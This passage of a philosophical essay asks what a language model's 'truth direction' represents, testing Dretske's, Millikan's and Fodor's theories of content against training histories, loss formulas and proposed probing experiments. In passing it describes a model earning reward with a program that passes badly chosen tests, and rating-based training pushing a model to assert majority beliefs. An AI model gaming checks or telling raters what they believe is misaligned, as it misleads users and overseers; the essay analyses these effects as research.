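However, Fodor asked for a principled end to the learning period, and a precise date can still be arbitrary. Developers may stop training because they have run out of money or text. The choice of date would hardly matter if models' abilities stabilised well before the end, but Wen and colleagues found that some abilities come and go throughout pretraining. In one test, a model saw a list of sums whose answers happened to run 1, 2, 3 and so on, and then had to solve a sum whose answer broke the pattern. OLMo3-32B was right 81 per cent of the time after 2.17 trillion tokens of training, 0 per cent after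 2.19 trillion, and 81.7 per cent after 2.21 trillion. Its scores on ordinary benchmarks held steady throughout.

Wen and colleagues also tested whether models judge claims by whether they are true or by whether they sound true. A model first saw obvious claims with the correct answers, such as "The Renaissance began in Japan" (false). It then had to judge 287 surprising truths, such as that silver conducts electricity better than copper, and 277 common misconceptions, such as that frogs are reptiles. Performance rose and fell repeatedly during training. The study measured the probabilities that the models gave to the answers "True" and "False" and did not probe their activations, so a truth direction may have been more stable than the answers. If it wasn't, stopping training a little earlier could have given the direction a different content on Dretske's theory.

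Developers also often train a released model further. *Believe It or Not* showed that training on new documents can make a truth direction fire for a falsehood, such as the claim that cakes should be baked at 450°F. If further training counts as a new learning period, it may have changed the direction's content, and the firing need not be a mistake. If it doesn't count, a defender of Dretske's theory needs a reason to exclude it, since it adjusts the weights in much the same way as pretraining.

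Models can learn from examples in a prompt even when their weights are fixed. When Wen and colleagues showed models several dozen film reviews with the labels "positive" and "negative" swapped, the larger models often applied the swapped labels to new reviews. Ravfogel and colleagues found that Llama-3-8B was about 4.5 times less likely to complete a statement correctly when two false sentences came before it instead of true ones. These effects disappear with the next prompt, so they are perhaps closer to playing along with someone during a conversation than to relearning a concept, but fixed weights alone still do not separate learning from use.

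### An experiment with clean text first

This suggests that ordinary training doesn't provide a learning period for a truth direction, but it doesn't rule one out. Researchers could try to create one by training a model first on text without popular falsehoods and then on text that includes them.

Doing this with ordinary text would be difficult. Someone would have to filter the falsehoods out of an enormous collection of documents, and the filter would miss any falsehood that its makers believed. A small artificial world avoids the problem. Suppose researchers number 10,000 real boxes, put one of 500 kinds of object in each, and write a program that produces short documents about them, such as "Box 212 contains a thimble. Box 4,127 contains a spoon." The statements are then true or false of actual boxes, and the researchers know which are true.

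The clean text can't consist only of truths, since the small models trained only on true examples never developed a truth direction. In the first stage, 99 per cent of documents could be accurate throughout, and the rest could name objects at random. With the random documents included, separating true from false would help the model predict the text, but no particular falsehood would occur often enough to count as popular.

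Once a truth direction has formed, the researchers fit a probe on some of the boxes and test it on others. If the probe fires 3,000 times without an error, they can be 95 per cent confident that fewer than 1 in 1,000 of its firings are for falsehoods. No measurement could establish the probability of 1 that Dretske requires. They then save the model, the direction and the threshold, which ends the learning period.

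In the second stage, they continue training on text in which most documents give the same wrong object for each of 500 boxes. Perhaps Box 212 now usually contains a spoon. (Repeated assertion stands in for wide belief, since a program wrote the documents.) They also train two other models for comparison:

| Model | Training text | If the direction fires for the 500 popular falsehoods, Dretske's theory implies that… |
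|---|---|---|
| Clean first | no popular falsehoods until the second stage | the firings are mistakes |
| Mixed | the same documents in random order | the firings are correct |
| Clean throughout | no popular falsehoods at any stage | something other than popularity caused the firings |

Further training may shift the model's activations so much that the saved direction no longer works. The researchers should therefore check that the direction still separates true from false statements about boxes that the new documents describe correctly. If it doesn't, we can conclude little from a firing for "Box 212 contains a spoon", because the firing may not be the same state as before.

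This design also helps Dretske answer Fodor's objection about the fox. The researchers can enter "Box 212 contains a spoon" into the model saved at the end of the first stage. If the direction doesn't fire, the popular falsehood would not have produced the state during the learning period. Fodor could reply that it would have done so if the documents asserting it had arrived earlier. But that would have changed the lessons, and different lessons could have taught any learner something else. His argument about the child was stronger because the fox would have produced the state without any change to the child's lessons.

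The clean-first and mixed models might end up firing for the same statements, but on Dretske's theory only one of them would be wrong about 500 boxes. An overseer would need the training records to interpret a firing, which would be inconvenient. History does settle some other questions about representation, even if this result seems absurd. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a photograph of Judy, who has an identical twin, Trudy. The photograph may look just as much like Trudy, but it is a photograph of Judy because she was in front of the camera.

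The "Swampman", a creature created by a chance lightning strike and physically identical to a human being, is a harder case for any historical theory. Artiga notes that many people have the intuition that it would have thoughts, although it has no history that could give them content. Someone who shares this intuition should probably also expect the clean-first and mixed models to have the same contents if their weights end up the same.

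A further weakness of the first stage is that, in clean text, the object most documents name for a box is always the one inside it. The direction's firing therefore carries both the information that a statement is true and the information that most documents agree with it. Removing popular falsehoods does not separate these two contents, and may even make them harder to separate.

Testing the direction on truths that no document asserts would help to distinguish a response to truth from a response to agreement with the documents. The first-stage documents could state, for example, that every box from 5,001 to 10,000 contains the same object as the box numbered 5,000 lower, and describe only some of the higher boxes individually. If the direction fires for correct statements about the remaining boxes, and not for incorrect ones, then by the end of the learning period it responds to more than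 agreement with what the documents assert. A model may fail this test simply because it is bad at inference, as small models might well be, so researchers would also have to check whether the model can use the rule when it completes sentences about those boxes.

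## What a truth direction was selected to indicate

The experiment with boxes tests a theory based on the information a state carried when its learning ended. In *Explaining Behavior* (1988), Dretske focused instead on why the rest of the system began to act on the state.

### The job of indicating

Ludwig (1993), in *Dretske on Explaining Behavior*, says that Dretske treats behaviour as a process in which an internal state C causes a movement M. Such a process can have two kinds of cause. A fall in a house's temperature below 68°F makes the thermostat turn on the heater, but it doesn't explain why the thermostat turns on the heater and not the washing machine. The thermostat does so because somebody wired it to the heater. Dretske calls the fall in temperature the triggering cause and the wiring work the structuring cause, and he thinks that people's reasons for acting are structuring causes.

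A state gets its content from the same kind of history. Suppose a kitten is learning to avoid dogs:

1. A state C of its brain occurs when a dog is near, so C indicates a dog. It has no particular effect yet on what the kitten does.
2. The kitten happens to climb a tree while C is occurring, and gets away.
3. The escape strengthens the link between C and climbing. This happens because C indicates dogs, since climbing at random moments would not have helped.
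4. C now has the function of indicating dogs. If a fox in poor light sets it off, the kitten climbs a tree for nothing, and C has failed to do its job.

An item can keep a function that it fails to perform. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* (2004) gives the example of a damaged pineal gland, which still has the function of secreting melatonin even if it no longer can. Similarly, when there is no dog, a state can't indicate one but can still have the function of doing so.

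This gives Dretske a better answer to Fodor's question about the fox that might have appeared during the lessons. The fox would have activated C, but if foxes leave kittens alone, climbing away from it would not have benefited the kitten. So foxes don't help explain why C came to control climbing, and C's content doesn't include them.

This answer is incomplete. C must indicate dogs before conditioning can give it a function for that reason, and Dretske still requires the probability of a dog, given C, to be 1 under suitable background conditions. If distant foxes also activate C under those conditions, C never indicated dogs. A truth direction that activates for popular falsehoods fails this requirement, as it did on the 1981 theory. Peter Godfrey-Smith's *Indication and adaptation* (1992) argues that Dretske's attempt to derive representation from correlation and function fails, though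 in ways that point towards a better theory.

### Functions without a guarantee

Teleosemantic theories derive content from functions, and some of them don't require a signal to guarantee that what it represents is the case. Ruth Millikan's main idea is that a signal represents whatever had to be the case for its users to benefit in the way that explains why they still exist. When a beaver slaps the water with its tail, other beavers dive for cover. Some slaps are false alarms, and the dives waste energy. But diving saved enough ancestral beavers from real danger to explain why beavers still respond to slaps, so a slap represents danger. Unlike Dretske's theory, Millikan's only requires the signal to have matched the danger often enough to be useful (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy).

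Karen Neander looks instead at how a system produces its states. On her account, if a sensory system evolved to produce a state in response to something, the state represents that thing. A frog's visual system responds to things that are small, dark and moving, but cannot detect whether they are nutritious. Neander therefore says that the frog's state represents something small, dark and moving, whereas Millikan says that it represents frog food.

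Both theories start from natural selection, although Millikan also allows for functions that come from learning. Natural selection is unlikely to have shaped the states at issue here, even in animals. Fodor doubted that it could act on details as fine as the firing of particular neurons, and a language model has no biological ancestors. Nicholas Shea's theory is easier to apply. It assigns functions to outcomes that a system produces from a range of inputs and in a range of conditions, and that some process has stabilised. That process can be natural selection, learning, or the outcome's contribution to the system's own survival. Shea also accepts functions that come from a designer, but that probably doesn't help with truth directions, because developers design the training procedure and not the direction.

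### Gradient descent as a source of functions

Training adjusts a model's weights by gradient descent, which changes each weight slightly in the direction that reduces the loss, a measure of how badly the model predicted the text. Goldstein and Levinstein regard this as a form of artificial selection and say that a configuration of weights gets its function from its role in reducing the loss. They acknowledge that changes to weights, unlike genetic mutations, are not random, but they don't think this matters because natural selection and training both have a clear goal that a system can pursue normally or abnormally.

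Coelho Mollo and Millière also treat learning as a source of functions, which makes error possible. In their example, a group of neurons in the visual cortex whose function is to detect edges misrepresents when it fires without an edge present. In *The Concept of Representation in ML*, Landau and Keren are more cautious. They follow Shea in thinking that a system without an evolutionary history could still acquire content through learning, but they argue that correlations between a model's states and the world cannot solve the disjunction problem alone. Researchers would also need to know which other parts of the model use a state, and how that use contributes to success or failure at some task.

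A simplified model of training shows what this would involve for a truth direction. Suppose that at some point in a text the next token will either assert a claim (y = 1) or deny it (y = 0), and that the model gives assertion the probability

p = σ(ws + b)

Here s is the claim's score along the truth direction, w is the weight that later layers give to that score, and b stands for everything else the model takes into account. The function σ turns any number into one between 0 and 1. The loss is −ln p if the text asserts the claim and −ln(1 − p) if it denies it. Gradient descent then changes w by an amount proportional to

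(y − p)s

When the direction fires, so that s is positive, w increases if the text goes on to assert the claim and decreases if the text denies it. Later layers therefore come to rely on the direction to the extent that it predicts what the text will assert, beyond what the rest of the model already predicts. The truth of the claim isn't in the formula, so it can affect w only by affecting what people write.

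In Dretske's account of conditioning, the kitten's state indicated dogs before it influenced climbing. Gradient descent differs, perhaps importantly, because it adjusts the earlier layers that produce the direction at the same time as the later layers that use it. In the small models that Ravfogel and colleagues trained, true and false examples separated at about the same time as the model began to use the difference. There may never have been a stage at which the direction indicated something but was not yet used. Millikan's theory handles this more easily, because it describes the producers and users of a signal as adapting to each other.

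Ludwig also objects that a belief has no fixed effect on behaviour. Someone who believes that you have insulted them may hit you, plot against you or do nothing, depending on what else they believe and want. Reinforcement strengthens a link between a state and one kind of movement, so it is hard to see how it could give a state effects that vary in this way. The firing of a truth direction has no fixed effect either. It may make a model more likely to answer TRUE when labelling statements, but have little effect on what the model writes for a liar in a short story. But gradient descent adjusts the direction's effects across millions of different passages, so Ludwig's objection seems weaker for a language model than for an animal.

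### Predicting what people write

Suppose a training passage reads "The share of their brains that people use is ten per cent". A model that gives "ten" a probability of 0.9, because that is what people usually write, has a loss of −ln 0.9, or 0.11, on that word. A model that gives it a probability of 0.2, because the claim is false, has a loss of −ln 0.2, or 1.61. Training would move the second model's probability towards the first's.

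Popular falsehoods don't have to be common to have this effect. Suppose that 950 of 1,000 passages assert truths and 50 assert popular falsehoods. One model gives the next word a probability of 0.9 every time. The other does so only for the truths, and gives the falsehoods 0.2. Their total losses are

1,000 × 0.105 ≈ 105

950 × 0.105 + 50 × 1.609 ≈ 181

The falsehoods make up 5 per cent of the passages but account for about 45 per cent of the second model's loss.

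Some writers know that the claim about the brain is wrong, of course. If a share q of them write "ten" and the rest write "a hundred", a model that divides its probability between the two has an average loss of

−q ln p − (1 − q) ln(1 − p)

where p is the probability it gives to "ten". This is lowest when p equals q. If 70 per cent of writers repeat the myth, the average loss is 0.61 for a model that gives "ten" a probability of 0.7, compared with 0.76 at 0.9 and 1.19 at 0.2. The best policy is to match the writers, whatever proportion of them are right.

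A model can predict text better still by inferring what kind of writer produced it, since someone writing a neuroscience textbook is unlikely to say "ten per cent". Goldstein and Levinstein point out that some understanding of physics would help a model to predict a physics textbook, and they suggest that next-word prediction selects for the ability to track the world. A model might use one state to track whether a claim is true and another to track how reliable the writer is, and combine them to predict what comes next. The first state would then seem to have the function of indicating truth.

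However, a state that indicated what careful writers assert would do that job equally well in most cases, and better when careful writers are wrong. Knowing the truth helps a model predict text only to the extent that the writer knew it too. For about thirty years, textbooks wrongly said that human cells have 48 chromosomes instead of 46, so a model predicting a textbook from 1940 should expect "48".

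The case for truth is stronger with arithmetic. People who write out sums of eleven-digit numbers have usually used a calculator, so the model will predict these sums best if it calculates correctly. If a state helps it do this, it is reasonable to say that the state's function is to indicate correctness, because what people write in these cases is almost always correct.

### Raters and automatic checks

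When developers train a model on human ratings, its success depends on what the raters will approve. Suppose that a share r of them believe the claim about the brain and approve only answers that agree with them. If the model asserts the claim with probability p, the average approval rate is

rp + (1 − r)(1 − p)

If r is 0.6, approval is highest when p is 1. Training the model to predict text by the same people would have left p at 0.6. Training on ratings can therefore make the model always state a majority view, although developers usually limit this effect by penalising large departures from the pretrained model.

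In *Making AI Intelligible*, Cappelen and Dever (2021) describe a similar arrangement in a fictional bank, where a neural network called SmartCredit gives each applicant a credit score. Its programmers trained it on millions of old cases by comparing its scores with the ones human assessors had given, not with what the applicants went on to repay. If the assessors had unfairly marked down people from one part of town, SmartCredit would have reduced its error by marking them down too. We could then ask whether a low score represents a bad risk or someone the assessors would have thought a bad risk.

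Cappelen and Dever think that the contents of an AI system depend on facts outside it. For the predicate "high risk", they adapt Saul Kripke's account of how words get their reference from a causal history. Their hypothesis about predication, the application of a property to a thing, also appeals to functions. Similarly, a truth direction's function might explain why its firing applies some property to a statement, while its causal history determines which property. If so, showing that training rewards the prediction of assertions would not settle the direction's content.

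Coelho Mollo and Millière claim that models trained on human ratings, in particular, stand in the kind of causal and historical relation to the world that meaning requires. That relation may be enough for a state to be about brains, but it doesn't determine whether a state means "true" or "believed by the raters".

In mathematics and programming, developers can use a program to check the model's answers. If the model gets a sum wrong, it gets no reward, however many people would have accepted the answer. The model succeeds because the checker accepts its answers, not because people believe them. But a checker can also accept wrong answers. If the model writes a program that passes three badly chosen tests, it earns the reward even if the program fails on every other input.

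The source of the feedback therefore affects which firings count as mistakes, if we assume that it gave the direction its job:

| Feedback from… | A claim succeeds if… | A firing for the ten-per-cent claim is… |
|---|---|---|
| prediction of text | people writing that kind of text assert it | correct, where most of them do |
| ratings by the public | most raters believe it | correct, if most of them do |
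| ratings by experts who look things up | their sources support it | mistaken |
| automatic checks | the checker accepts it | hard to assess, since no check covers it |

Most recent models have had several of these kinds of feedback, one after another. Biological functions can change when selection changes in a similar way. A penguin's flippers no longer have the function of flight, though its ancestors' wings did, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes "modern history" theories on which recent selection determines function. On such a theory, a long period of training on checked answers could give a truth direction a new function. But the model would have to use the direction during that training, perhaps in keeping or correcting a line of working. Otherwise, the training could improve the model's mathematics without changing the direction's function.

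### Flies and black specks

Fodor doubted that selection could fix contents at all. Suppose the flies in a frog's pond are the only small, dark, moving things there. A frog that snaps at flies will do exactly as well as one that snaps at small, dark, moving specks, because they snap at the same things. We can say that the frog's detector has the function of detecting flies or of detecting specks. If the choice is up to us, then so is the content, and appealing to selection hasn't explained content in naturalistic terms.

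The usual reply is that only one of the properties explains the animal's success. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of rabbits that freeze when they see a dog. The neurons involved also respond to things that merely look like dogs, but those things don't eat rabbits. The rabbits' ancestors survived because they avoided dogs. Nicholas Agar objects that this explanation doesn't really support the content "dog" either, because what mattered was that the dog was a predator with certain characteristics.

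Philosophers also still disagree about what the frog's state represents. Agar thinks it represents small, dark, moving food, and Manolo Martínez thinks it represents a fly. Artiga argues in *Beyond Black Dots and Nutritious Things* that no existing account solves the problem, and proposes a version of teleosemantics based on explanation.

Fodor's argument needs two properties that always occur together. Truth and assertion do not always occur together in a model's training text, because some passages assert popular falsehoods. The thousand passages above included 50 such cases, and they made a large difference to the loss. Training can therefore select for one property over the other, whereas selection in the frog's pond could not favour detecting flies over detecting specks. But these cases favour assertion over truth as what the direction was selected to indicate, because predicting a popular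 falsehood reduces the loss as much as predicting a truth. Similarly, if some of the specks in the pond were small beetles as nourishing as the flies, "food" would explain the frog's success better than "fly" does.

Someone who thinks the direction was selected to indicate truth could reply that writers agree with each other mainly because there are facts to agree about, and that their assertions would be much harder to predict without those facts. This is reasonable for most of the text. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses an antelope whose altered haemoglobin took up more oxygen, so it could climb to higher ground, find better pasture and become healthier. Every step helped to explain why the trait spread, so it is hard to pick one as the function. Similarly, the model's success usually depends on the whole chain from truth through belief to assertion. When the claim is a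 popular falsehood, though, the chain starts with the belief, and the direction helps the model predict the text just as well. Some of the successes that explain why later layers use the direction therefore don't involve truth. Others, such as predicting the statements of unreliable narrators, don't involve belief, so the loss also favours "asserted in text of this kind" over "widely believed".

Not everyone will accept that a state represents whatever made it useful. Paul Pietroski imagined creatures called kimu that enjoy seeing red and climb a hill each dawn to look at it. This happens to keep them away from the snorf, predators that hunt in the valley. On Millikan's theory, the state that red produces in them represents the absence of snorf, even in a kimu that has never seen one. Pietroski finds that absurd and says the state represents red. Millikan accepts the consequence. Those who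 side with Pietroski can resist the argument that a truth direction represents "asserted", but that doesn't show that it represents "true". Neander's theory, which says that the kimu represent red, requires the system to be sensitive to what it represents. A model processing the claim about Kirkby Underwood is sensitive to the words, not to anything in Lincolnshire. If her theory extends beyond perception, it suggests that the direction represents some property of the sentence, such as how well it fits what the model has stored.

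Fodor's original argument also applies again when the feedback comes from automatic checks. Every claim the checker accepts is both true and mathematical, so this training can't determine whether the direction was selected to indicate "true" or "mathematically correct". If a direction trained this way activates for the claim about the brain, we can't say whether it misrepresents that claim as true or merely responds to something outside its function.

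### What the direction contributes

The argument for "asserted" assumes that the model needs the truth direction to predict popular falsehoods, but another part of the model could have memorised that people write "ten per cent" about the brain. In the formula for the change in w, p would then already be close to y for that claim, so training would put almost no pressure on the direction to fire. The direction could specialise in claims where tracking the truth does help with prediction. If it still fired for the ten-per-cent claim, that firing would not help explain why later layers use the direction, so it could be a mistake.

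Researchers could look for this by removing the direction's contribution. While the model reads passages that assert familiar truths, obscure truths and popular falsehoods, they would move its activations along θ to the midpoint between true and false, which makes s zero for every claim. They would then measure how much the loss rises for each kind of passage. Suppose the direction normally fires for the popular falsehoods. If removing its contribution makes those falsehoods harder to predict, firing for them is useful to the model and is probably part of the direction's function. If only the truths become harder to predict, the firings for falsehoods look like errors.

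Results from a finished model would not be conclusive, because a state can be useful now for something it wasn't originally useful for. The researchers would have to repeat the test on versions of the model saved earlier in training, including some from the period when the later layers began to rely on the direction. They would also need to compare passages that are equally predictable without the direction, because a myth that people always repeat in the same words is easy to predict even without it, so the loss would rise little.

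## Fodor's asymmetric dependence applied to truth directions

On both of Dretske's theories, we need a model's training history to say which firings are mistakes. Fodor's solution to the disjunction problem mostly doesn't require that history. According to Slater, Dretske looks at how a state acquired the function of carrying information, while Fodor looks at how the state's causes depend on one another now. Fodor published the solution in *Psychosemantics* (1987) and revised it in "A Theory of Content" (1990).

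### Three conditions

On Fodor's theory, a state S represents Xs if:

1. It is a law that Xs cause S.
2. Anything else that causes S does so only because Xs do, and Xs would still cause S if it did not.
3. This dependence holds at a time and not through history.

Cohen, in *Information and Content*, expresses the second condition as two conditionals. If the law linking Xs to S failed, the law linking Ys to S would fail too, but if the law linking Ys to S failed, the law linking Xs to S would still hold. These laws apply only when other things are equal, so a dog that fails to cause the dog-state in a pitch-dark room is not an exception.

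A distant fox causes the dog-state because it looks like a dog. If dogs stopped causing the state, foxes would stop too. But if the person bought better glasses, foxes would stop causing it and dogs would still cause it. The law about dogs is therefore basic, so the state represents dogs and the fox causes a mistake. The theory also covers causes that involve no mistake. For example, the question "What kind of animal is named 'Fido'?" makes people think of dogs, but only because dogs themselves can cause that thought.

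The content "dog or fox" fails for a similar reason, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. If dogs stopped causing the state, it would no longer be a law that dogs or foxes cause it. But that law could also fail because foxes had dropped out, and dogs would still cause the state. (The encyclopedia's *Notes to Causal Theories of Mental Content* add that Fodor himself explained this step differently in 1987 and in 1990.)

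The third condition excludes cases like Pavlov's dogs. The bell makes a dog salivate only because food did so first, but salivation doesn't represent food. In Cohen's example, someone learns to think of aardvarks entirely from pictures. Real aardvarks came to cause the thought only because pictures did first. Fodor holds that the dependence now runs the other way, since pictures would not cause the thought unless aardvarks did.

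The 1990 version also requires that Xs have caused S at least once. Apart from this requirement, history is irrelevant. In the experiment with numbered boxes, Dretske's theory assigned different contents to the model trained on clean text first and the model trained on mixed text. If the two models ended up with the same weights, Fodor's theory would assign them the same content.

### Two laws about the direction

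Suppose that two laws hold for a trained model: true statements make its truth direction fire, and so do popular falsehoods.

The argument that the direction represents truth follows the fox example. The direction fires for "People use only ten per cent of their brains" because the claim passes for a truth. If the model lost whatever makes the direction fire for "Paris is in France" and all other truths, the direction would presumably stop firing for the brain claim too, since a model has no obvious reason to have a separate mechanism for myths. But developers could correct the model about the brain and every other popular falsehood without changing how the direction responds to "Paris is in France". The law about popular falsehoods therefore depends on the law about truths, but not the reverse, so the firing for the brain claim is a mistake.

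The argument for "widely asserted" adds a third law, that statements widely asserted in the training text make the direction fire. If the text had never mentioned where Paris is, the direction would not fire for "Paris is in France". If writers had been wrong about most of geography, it would fire for their errors. So truths make the direction fire only because writers assert them, while widely asserted statements would make it fire even if they were false. On this argument, the direction fires correctly for the brain claim.

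The two arguments compare the law about truths with different rival laws, and the first probably uses the wrong one. Fodor's second condition concerns things that cause a state "qua" what they are, and no statement makes the direction fire because it is false. If popular falsehoods make it fire because writers assert them, the relevant rival is the law about assertion. That law also covers most truths, whereas a law about foxes covers no dogs.

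| Break the law that… | by… | Does the other law survive? | Favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| popular falsehoods cause firing | correcting the model about them | Truths still cause firing | "true" |
| truths cause firing | removing the machinery that responds to them | Popular falsehoods stop causing firing | "true" |
| asserted statements cause firing | erasing what the model learned from the text | Truths stop causing firing, except any the model can work out | "widely asserted" |
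| truths cause firing | making the writers wrong | Asserted statements still cause firing | "widely asserted" |

Fodor's conditions do not specify where along the chain to break a law, and the second and fourth rows break the same law at opposite ends. Removing the model's machinery breaks it near the firing and stops everything, while making the writers wrong breaks it near the facts and leaves the rest of the chain working.

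The fourth row also seems to violate the third condition, because the writers' errors would have to come before training. But a version of that row holds at a single time. If governments redrew every border tonight, the law about truths would fail for statements like "Paris is in France" without any change to the model. The law about assertion would still hold, as long as it refers to the training text and not to text written afterward.

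Someone who favours "true" could argue that the training text is like the aardvark pictures, in that the model needed it to learn but no longer depends on it. However, a person who learned from pictures can go to a zoo and recognise an aardvark without them, whereas a model that learned about Kirkby Underwood from text has no other access to the village. The comparison works better for the unwritten sum, if the model can calculate the answer and the direction fires for it.

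### The way a dog looks

The argument for "widely asserted" has the same form as an objection that Fodor discusses himself. Suppose, unrealistically, that dogs cause the dog-state only by producing one kind of image on the retina. If such images stopped causing the state, dogs would stop causing it too. But if dogs came to look different, dogs would stop causing it and the images would still do so. The law about images is therefore more basic than the law about dogs, and the state seems to represent an image. (Why a state should represent a remote cause and not a nearer one is the distality problem, which every causal theory faces.)

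Fodor answers that there is no definite set of images to serve as the content. A smell or a glimpse may be enough to make someone who knows about cows think of one. *Naturalizing Content* (Boghossian) quotes his claim that "just about any proximal display might mediate the relation between cows and cow-thoughts". A list of these displays would never end, and Fodor doesn't allow an endless list joined by "or" to be the content of a simple symbol. Boghossian thinks this can be doubted but accepts it for the sake of argument. *Fodor's Asymmetric Causal Dependency Theory and Proximal Projections* (Adams and Aizawa, 1997) disputes both of Fodor's reasons.

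Having many images instead of one may only replace one problem with another. If one doggish image stopped causing the state, dogs would still cause it through the others. If dogs stopped causing it because they had all come to look and sound different, each of the old images would still cause it. No law would then be basic, and Fodor's conditions would not assign the state a content.

Fodor's answer has some force when applied to text. Many kinds of sentence could teach a model that Paris is in France, including hotel reviews and railway timetables, and nobody could list them all. But "widely asserted in the training text" is a single property that covers many of them. The obvious way to say what images of dogs have in common is that they look like dogs, which mentions dogs again. "Widely asserted" doesn't mention truth, so it is a more serious rival to "true" than the images are to "dog".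 It is a less serious rival if the model infers facts from hints that no writer meant as assertions, because the set of such hints is open-ended.

The same reasoning can count against "widely asserted". In the simplified model that Ravfogel and colleagues studied, the direction depended on whether an attribute matched the one the model had memorised. If a match stopped causing the direction to fire, assertion would stop causing it to fire too. But a match could make it fire however the attribute had entered the weights, even if a researcher had put it there by hand. The law about matches is therefore more basic than the law about assertion, and the direction would represent "matches what the model has stored". Anyone who says the direction represents "widely asserted" instead needs a reason that doesn't also favour "true" over "widely asserted".

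### Kinds that the thinker can't tell apart

People once used "jade" for two minerals, jadeite and nephrite, without being able to distinguish them. The Stanford Encyclopedia uses this as a counterexample to Fodor. If jadeite couldn't cause the thought of jade, neither could nephrite, and vice versa. Since the law linking each mineral to the thought depends on the other law, Fodor's theory implies that the thought represents neither mineral. It also implies that the thought doesn't represent jade, because the law linking jade to the thought would fail if either of the other two did.

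A truth and a falsehood can have the same textual support. For example, three websites might correctly place one village in Lincolnshire and wrongly place another in Norfolk because all three copied a misprint. If the wording and the number of mentions are the same, a model can't tell which claim is wrong. Anything that stopped the direction from firing for all truths with this kind of support would also stop it for all such falsehoods, and vice versa. Neither law is therefore basic, and by the reasoning about jade, "supported by the text" isn't the content either.

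Boghossian objects that Fodor's theory makes what we can think depend on what we can tell apart. He imagines a liquid, ABC, that can be told apart from water only in conditions no human could survive, such as the inside of a black hole. Our word "water" doesn't apply to ABC, even though we would always mistake ABC for water. Similarly, a person who can't check a misprinted statement can still wonder whether it is true.

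Fodor responded by requiring that Xs have actually caused the state. This excludes ABC if it has never made anyone think of water. Boghossian answers that even if our lakes contained traces of ABC, it would still be an impurity and not water. The requirement excludes even less for truth directions, because falsehoods have already activated them.

A model can distinguish popular falsehoods from truths more easily than it can detect the misprint, because some of the training text debunks those falsehoods. With a reliable map, the model could detect the misprint too. So the objection depends partly on which sources of evidence we count as available to the model.

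### Adding the direction by hand

A well-placed microelectrode could presumably cause the dog-state in someone's brain, and it would do so even if dogs couldn't. The law about microelectrodes therefore doesn't depend on the law about dogs, and the second condition fails. Frederick Adams and Kenneth Aizawa raised this objection in 1994. The Stanford Encyclopedia comments that if scientists can induce nearly any brain state artificially, hardly any state will meet Fodor's conditions.

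The corresponding intervention on a language model is to add a multiple of θ to an activation x, as Marks and Tegmark did. The score along the direction then becomes

s(x + αθ) = s(x) + α|θ|²

where α sets how much of θ the researcher adds. A statement that scored below zero makes the direction fire once α is greater than −s(x)/|θ|². In the earlier example with two numbers, θ was (3, 1), so |θ|² is 10, and the statement at (1, 3) scored −3. Adding 0.4θ raises its score to 1. This follows from the geometry alone, and would be so if no true statement had ever made the direction fire.

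The 1990 wording, which Mariano also sets out in *Double Disjunctivitis*, applies the second condition only to things that actually cause the state. A model that no one has altered in this way would therefore meet that condition. But it is hard to accept that Marks and Tegmark's experiment would then have removed the content of the direction in their copy of LLaMA-13B, while the same direction in an identical copy kept its content.

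A better reply is to count only causes that reach the activation through the model's input. This rule doesn't mention meaning, and it is easier to apply to a language model than to a brain, which has no single channel for input. But some inputs may also be independent causes. Mariano argues that such causes are common, and describes someone who produces the letters "cow" because they remember seeing them carved on a tree. A meaningless string of characters might also push an activation past the threshold by accident, even if truths had no effect. There are so many possible strings that one like this probably exists for most directions.

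### Whether the dependence presupposes meaning

Several critics charge Fodor with circularity. They ask why foxes should be able to cause a certain chemical event in the brain only because dogs can. Fodor can't answer that the event means "dog" and that people mistake foxes for dogs, because the dependence was supposed to explain the meaning.

The claim that popular falsehoods "pass for truths" is open to the same charge. To avoid it, we would have to say how a popular falsehood resembles a truth without assuming that the model takes it for one. A fox resembles a dog in shape, but the claim about the brain resembles the claim about Paris mainly in that many writers assert both, often in the same confident style. Without the circularity, the argument for "true" looks very much like the argument for "widely asserted".

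Cohen finds another circularity in the phrase "other things being equal". People need a microscope to see a paramecium but can't see an aardvark through one, so the right conditions depend on what the thought represents. Similarly, suppose a direction doesn't fire for the claim about Kirkby Underwood. If its content is "true", we can excuse the failure because the model lacks information about the village, but if its content is "widely asserted", not firing isn't a failure. We would therefore have to know the content before deciding whether this counts against the law.

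Boghossian directs the charge at one of Fodor's formulations, on which a state represents cows if some possible situation where only cows cause it is closer to the actual one than any where other things cause it and cows don't. Both "true" and "widely asserted" seem to pass this test. A model whose direction fires only for truths is closer to an ordinary model than one whose direction fires only for falsehoods, and the same holds for widely asserted statements and those that aren't. The test could separate cows from cats because nothing is both, but it has trouble separating truth from wide assertion because most widely asserted statements are true.

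Fodor also has to measure closeness without referring to meaning. He argues that making "water" pick out only XYZ, the imaginary liquid that passes for water, would take an extra change, because speakers would have to give up their intention to apply the word to the same kind of stuff as their local samples. Boghossian objects that an intention has a content, so Fodor can't count giving it up as part of the distance. In purely physical terms, a slight change to our noses that let us smell XYZ might make XYZ the easier liquid to pick out.

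For a language model, researchers could measure closeness by how much the weights would have to change. Redrawing the borders would require no change to the weights, but it would change the world outside the model enormously. If we count that change too, removing some of the model's machinery is a much smaller step. The closest situation in which truths stop causing firing would then be one in which assertion also stops causing it, and the asymmetry in favour of "widely asserted" would disappear. Even with an exact measurement of the weights, we would still have to choose between these comparisons.

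### Which interventions test the conditions

Researchers can test for dependence at a time by removing components of a trained model. They could replace a component's output with its average over many inputs, so that it no longer varies with the statement, and then check which statements still activate the direction. The component must come before the direction in the model, because Fodor's conditions concern what causes a state. Goldstein and Levinstein cite evidence about a state's effects, namely that a model's outputs depend on its internal states.

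A simplified model shows what the results could mean. Let a statement's score be

s = g(aA + cC) − 0.5

where A is 1 if the training text widely asserts the statement and 0 otherwise, and C is 1 if the model can work out for itself that the statement is true. The numbers a and c are the strengths of these two routes, and g is the strength of the machinery they share. Set all three to 1 at the start, and suppose that the model can't work out where Paris is. Removing a component sets its strength to 0.

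| Component removed | Paris is in France | The unwritten sum | Ten per cent of the brain |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | fires | fires | fires |
| a (memory of the text) | does not fire | fires | does not fire |
| c (working things out) | fires | does not fire | fires |
| g (shared machinery) | does not fire | does not fire | does not fire |

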